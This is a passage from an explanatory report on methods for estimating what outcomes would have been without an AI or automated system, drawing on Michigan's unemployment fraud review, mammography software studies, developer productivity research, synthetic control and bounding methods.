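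Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency carried out a review of this kind after a computer program falsely accused thousands of people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final counts.

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
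|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. The review put right a serious injustice, but the 70% does not measure how many false accusations the old process would have avoided. The reasons for the reversals show why. They appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had had some involvement:

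- In 72%, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter to decide whether they had worked in a given week. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.
- In 15%, staff reached the claimant and learned something new.
- In 7.5%, relevant information had arrived after the original decision.
- In 5%, the agency had not overpaid the claimant at all.
- In 0.5%, the state's hearing office had sent the case back.

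If caseworkers in the old process would have averaged wages in the same way, most of these reversals reflect a change in the rule. The 15% in which staff reached the claimant more likely result from automation, since a caseworker might have phoned the claimant before accusing them. At that point the agency had reversed 47.5% of the 14,454 findings it had reviewed. Leaving out every reversal that relied on the later rule or on later information reduces this to 2.6%. Adding back those in which staff reached the claimant raises it to about 10%. How many of the errors to attribute to automation therefore depends on what one assumes about the old caseworkers, and the review collected no evidence about them.

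The review comes closer to the rebuilt-alternative comparison, because it shows what trained staff decide under the corrected rules. It is incomplete even for that purpose, because the agency re-examined only findings of fraud and so learned nothing about fraud that the program missed. The gap between 85% and 44% also doesn't show that investigators prevented half of the mistakes, because the cases they handled may have been different from the start.

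### People and sites without the system

Some people or sites may still work without the system, or may have adopted it late enough to leave useful records of work without it. Comparing them with users gives an estimate of the system's effect compared with never adopting it, if both groups would have performed equally well without the system, or at least changed by the same amount over time.

Computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, shows how long the answer can take. American regulators approved it in 1998, and Medicare soon began paying extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of screening mammograms.

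Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied records from 43 facilities for 1998 to 2002. Only seven of them adopted computer-aided detection software in that period. At those seven, radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer after adoption, down from 90.2% before, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

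Early adopters might still have been learning to use the software, so Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when it was already common. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. They detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

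By then the non-users were a minority and may have been unusual. Lehman and colleagues also studied radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, and found that they were less likely to find a cancer when they used it. Deskilling cannot explain that result, because it would have made their unaided reading worse. Both studies were possible because a research network had routinely recorded who used the software and which women later developed cancer. Neither study is evidence about the much newer AI in the Swedish MASAI trial.

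#### When people choose when to adopt

Users of many AI tools decide when to start, and their reason for starting can also affect the outcome. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found that programmers worked in more programming languages after they began using Claude Code. But some programmers may have installed the agent because they had already decided to build something in an unfamiliar language. About two-thirds of the increase remained after excluding all code that Claude had helped to write, so the agent's own output doesn't explain most of it. This check cannot show whether the decision to use a new language came before the decision to use Claude Code, and the paper presents its results as associations.

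How an analyst dates the adoption of AI can also create a false effect. If a scientist's adoption is dated by the first paper that shows signs of AI use, the adoption month always has a paper in it, so it looks unusually productive even if AI does nothing. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) simulated this and found that the false gain lasted one month. In the simulation, comparing later months with the years before language models correctly gave an effect of about zero. In the real data, the same comparison gave a positive effect. The comparison avoids the dating problem, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that scientists who were about to become more productive were also keener to try AI.

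An analyst can instead compare each person's work at different times. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks and compared each engineer's weeks of heavier and lighter Copilot use, adjusting for time spent coding. This method assumes that nothing else that affects output varies with Copilot use between weeks of equal coding time. The assumption would fail if, for example, engineers used Copilot more when their tasks were easier, so the study tested for easier tasks and six other explanations. Even if the assumption holds, the result is closer to what the switch-off comparison measures, because an engineer in a light week is still used to working with Copilot.

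### Building a comparison from several sites

If no single site resembles the benefits office, a mixture of several might. **Synthetic control** gives each candidate site a weight, chosen so that the weighted average followed the office's error rate closely before the system arrived. The same average afterwards then stands in for the office without the system:

estimated effect = office's error rate − Σ wⱼ × error rate at site j,

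where the weights wⱼ add up to 1. The method assumes that the match would have continued, and that the system has not affected the other sites. It also needs a good run of measurements from before adoption, so it cannot help an office that never measured its old process.

*Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) used the method to study California's tobacco-control programme, which began after a vote in 1988. The study excluded states that had introduced large programmes of their own or raised tobacco taxes sharply, leaving 38 for comparison. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person each year than the mixture of those states predicted.

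A similar rule may leave no candidates for AI, because every comparable office has bought a system too. If the analyst uses those offices anyway, the result is

estimated effect = effect at this office − weighted average effect at the others.

Suppose the system lowers errors by two percentage points at the benefits office and by 1.5 points at each of the others. Comparing the benefits office with the others gives an estimate of half a point. The estimate would be zero if errors fell by two points at every office, and also if the system had no effect anywhere. The calculation can therefore show whether the benefits office has gained more from AI than the others, but not whether any of them was right to adopt it.

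Analysts can compare the benefits office with offices that have not yet adopted AI only until the last one adopts it, as in a staggered rollout. They could also look for comparison offices abroad, or for similar work still done without AI. But the more a site differs from the benefits office, the less reason there is to expect the two to respond alike to a recession or a change in the rules.

### Asking how the work would have gone

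Asking someone to estimate the missing outcome takes much less effort. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that self-reports are the most common evidence on programmers' productivity, though these reports may not match programmers' actual output.

A language model can also make the estimate. A METR analysis used 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026. One model shortened the transcripts, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. The analyst divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counted as the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

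The analysis calls this ratio a "soft upper bound" on the true productivity gain, for several reasons. People use the agent on tasks where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their day. They also use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a check of eight proposed code changes by one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Staff also specialise, so without AI they would often have been faster than the generic engineer in the estimate.

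These corrections can be large. Suppose someone works with the agent for four hours a day with a ratio of 4, and spends another four hours in meetings. If 47% of the estimated time went on tasks with no value, the ratio on useful work falls to 4 × 0.53 ≈ 2.1. The gain over the whole day is then

(4 × 2.1 + 4 × 1) ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6.

Extra tasks usually have some value, so the true figure would be somewhat higher than 1.6.

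METR compared the model's estimates with 34 made by staff. The model's were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and most were higher. But the staff were also guessing, since nobody had done the tasks without AI, so agreement between the two sets would not prove that either was right.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The workers reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on the question's wording. The gap fits the idea that AI leads people to take on less important tasks.

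Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own employees, who knew about earlier mistakes in such estimates, reported the smallest gains. METR could examine public work by two of the seven people who reported the largest gains, and it concluded that both had overstated the change. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025. In METR's first trial, that same spring, AI slowed developers down while they believed it was saving them time. The trial covered different people, so it does not refute the survey.

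The survey's questions don fully specify what working without AI means. One asks how long equally valuable work would have taken "if you had not had access to AI". A respondent could imagine losing the tools today or never having relied on them during their career, and their estimates for the two cases may differ greatly.

### Setting limits on the answer

When some of the evidence is missing, an analyst can calculate the lowest and highest values that the missing part allows. Suppose the benefits office makes errors on 6% of claims with its AI system. Its old records show an error rate of 8%, but they cover only the types of claim that make up 70% of today's work. If x is the rate at which the old process would have made errors on the other 30%, its overall rate would have been

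0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × x = 5.6% + 0.3x.

If nothing is known about x, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the old process would have made errors on between 5.6% and 35.6% of claims. With these **bounds**, the system could have done anything from raising the error rate by 0.4 percentage points to lowering it by almost 30. The bounds are wide, but they narrow the disagreement to whether the old process would have been wrong on more than about 1.3% of the newer types of claim. If it would have been, the system has reduced errors.

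Further assumptions narrow the range. If the newer claims are at least as error-prone as the old ones, but no more than twice as error-prone, x lies between 8% and 16%. The old process would then have made errors on 8.0% to 10.4% of all claims, so the system lowers the error rate by 2.0 to 4.4 percentage points.

Both ranges also assume that the old 8% would have held until today. If it could have drifted to between 7% and 9%, and the newer claims are still between one and two times as error-prone, the second range widens to between 7.0% and 11.7%. Chance variation in the old records would widen it further.

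Michigan's review shows how such limits protect against a hasty conclusion. The Associated Press (2017) reported in January that 93% of the first 22,427 cases reviewed, or roughly 20,900, were mistaken findings. There were about 53,600 cases in total, so without any assumption about the rest, between 39% and 97% of all the findings were mistaken. The finished review covered somewhat more cases and reversed 70%. Applying the 93% rate to every case would have given a much too high estimate, because the first batch contained only decisions that the computer had made alone.

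#### Limits for an updated model

Chen and Oberst use the same approach to judge a new version of a model from a trial of earlier ones. Their method needs three assumptions:

- For the same alert, a patient does at least as well if the alert comes from a better-performing model, because doctors trust it more.
- When a model gives no alert, doctors act as they would without any model.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum. For the share of patients who survive, these are 0% and 100%.

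The analyst then goes through the patients group by group. If the new version gives no alert for a group, the group's outcome equals that of similar patients in the trial who had no alert. If the new version alerts for a group that a weaker model in the trial also flagged, the outcome in the trial is a lower limit for the outcome under the new version. If it alerts for a group that no model in the trial flagged, the outcome could be anything from the minimum to the maximum.

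Chen and Oberst illustrate this with simulated patients in four equal-sized groups, A to D. One model in the trial alerted for group B, another for groups C and D, and a control group had no alerts. Both new versions are more accurate than either model in the trial.

| Survival | A | B | C | D | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 30% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Alert from a model in the trial | not tried | 94% | 84% | 74% | |
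| New version alerting for B, C and D | 30% | 94–100% | 84–100% | 74–100% | 70–82.5% |
| New version alerting for A and B | 0–100% | 94–100% | 30% | 20% | 36–62.5% |

With the better of the two models in the trial, 57% of patients survived. The version that alerts for B, C and D must do better, since its lowest possible survival rate is 70%. The version that alerts for A and B could do better or worse, although it predicts illness more accurately (62.5% of its predictions are right, against 47.5%). Patients in group A are the most likely to fall ill, but in the simulation an alert helps them little, perhaps because doctors are already watching them.

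This mainly helps compare the new version with the previous one. Because the trial had a control group, it also gives limits on the new version's effect compared with having no model, given how doctors worked at the time of the trial. Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in a trial, so that fewer groups of patients go without an alert from any model and analysts can test the assumptions.

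Reorganisation is most likely to break the second assumption. Doctors who have relied on alerts for years may assume that a patient without one is safe, and check less carefully than doctors who never had a model. Patients without an alert would then do worse than the control group did, and the true result could fall outside the calculated limits.
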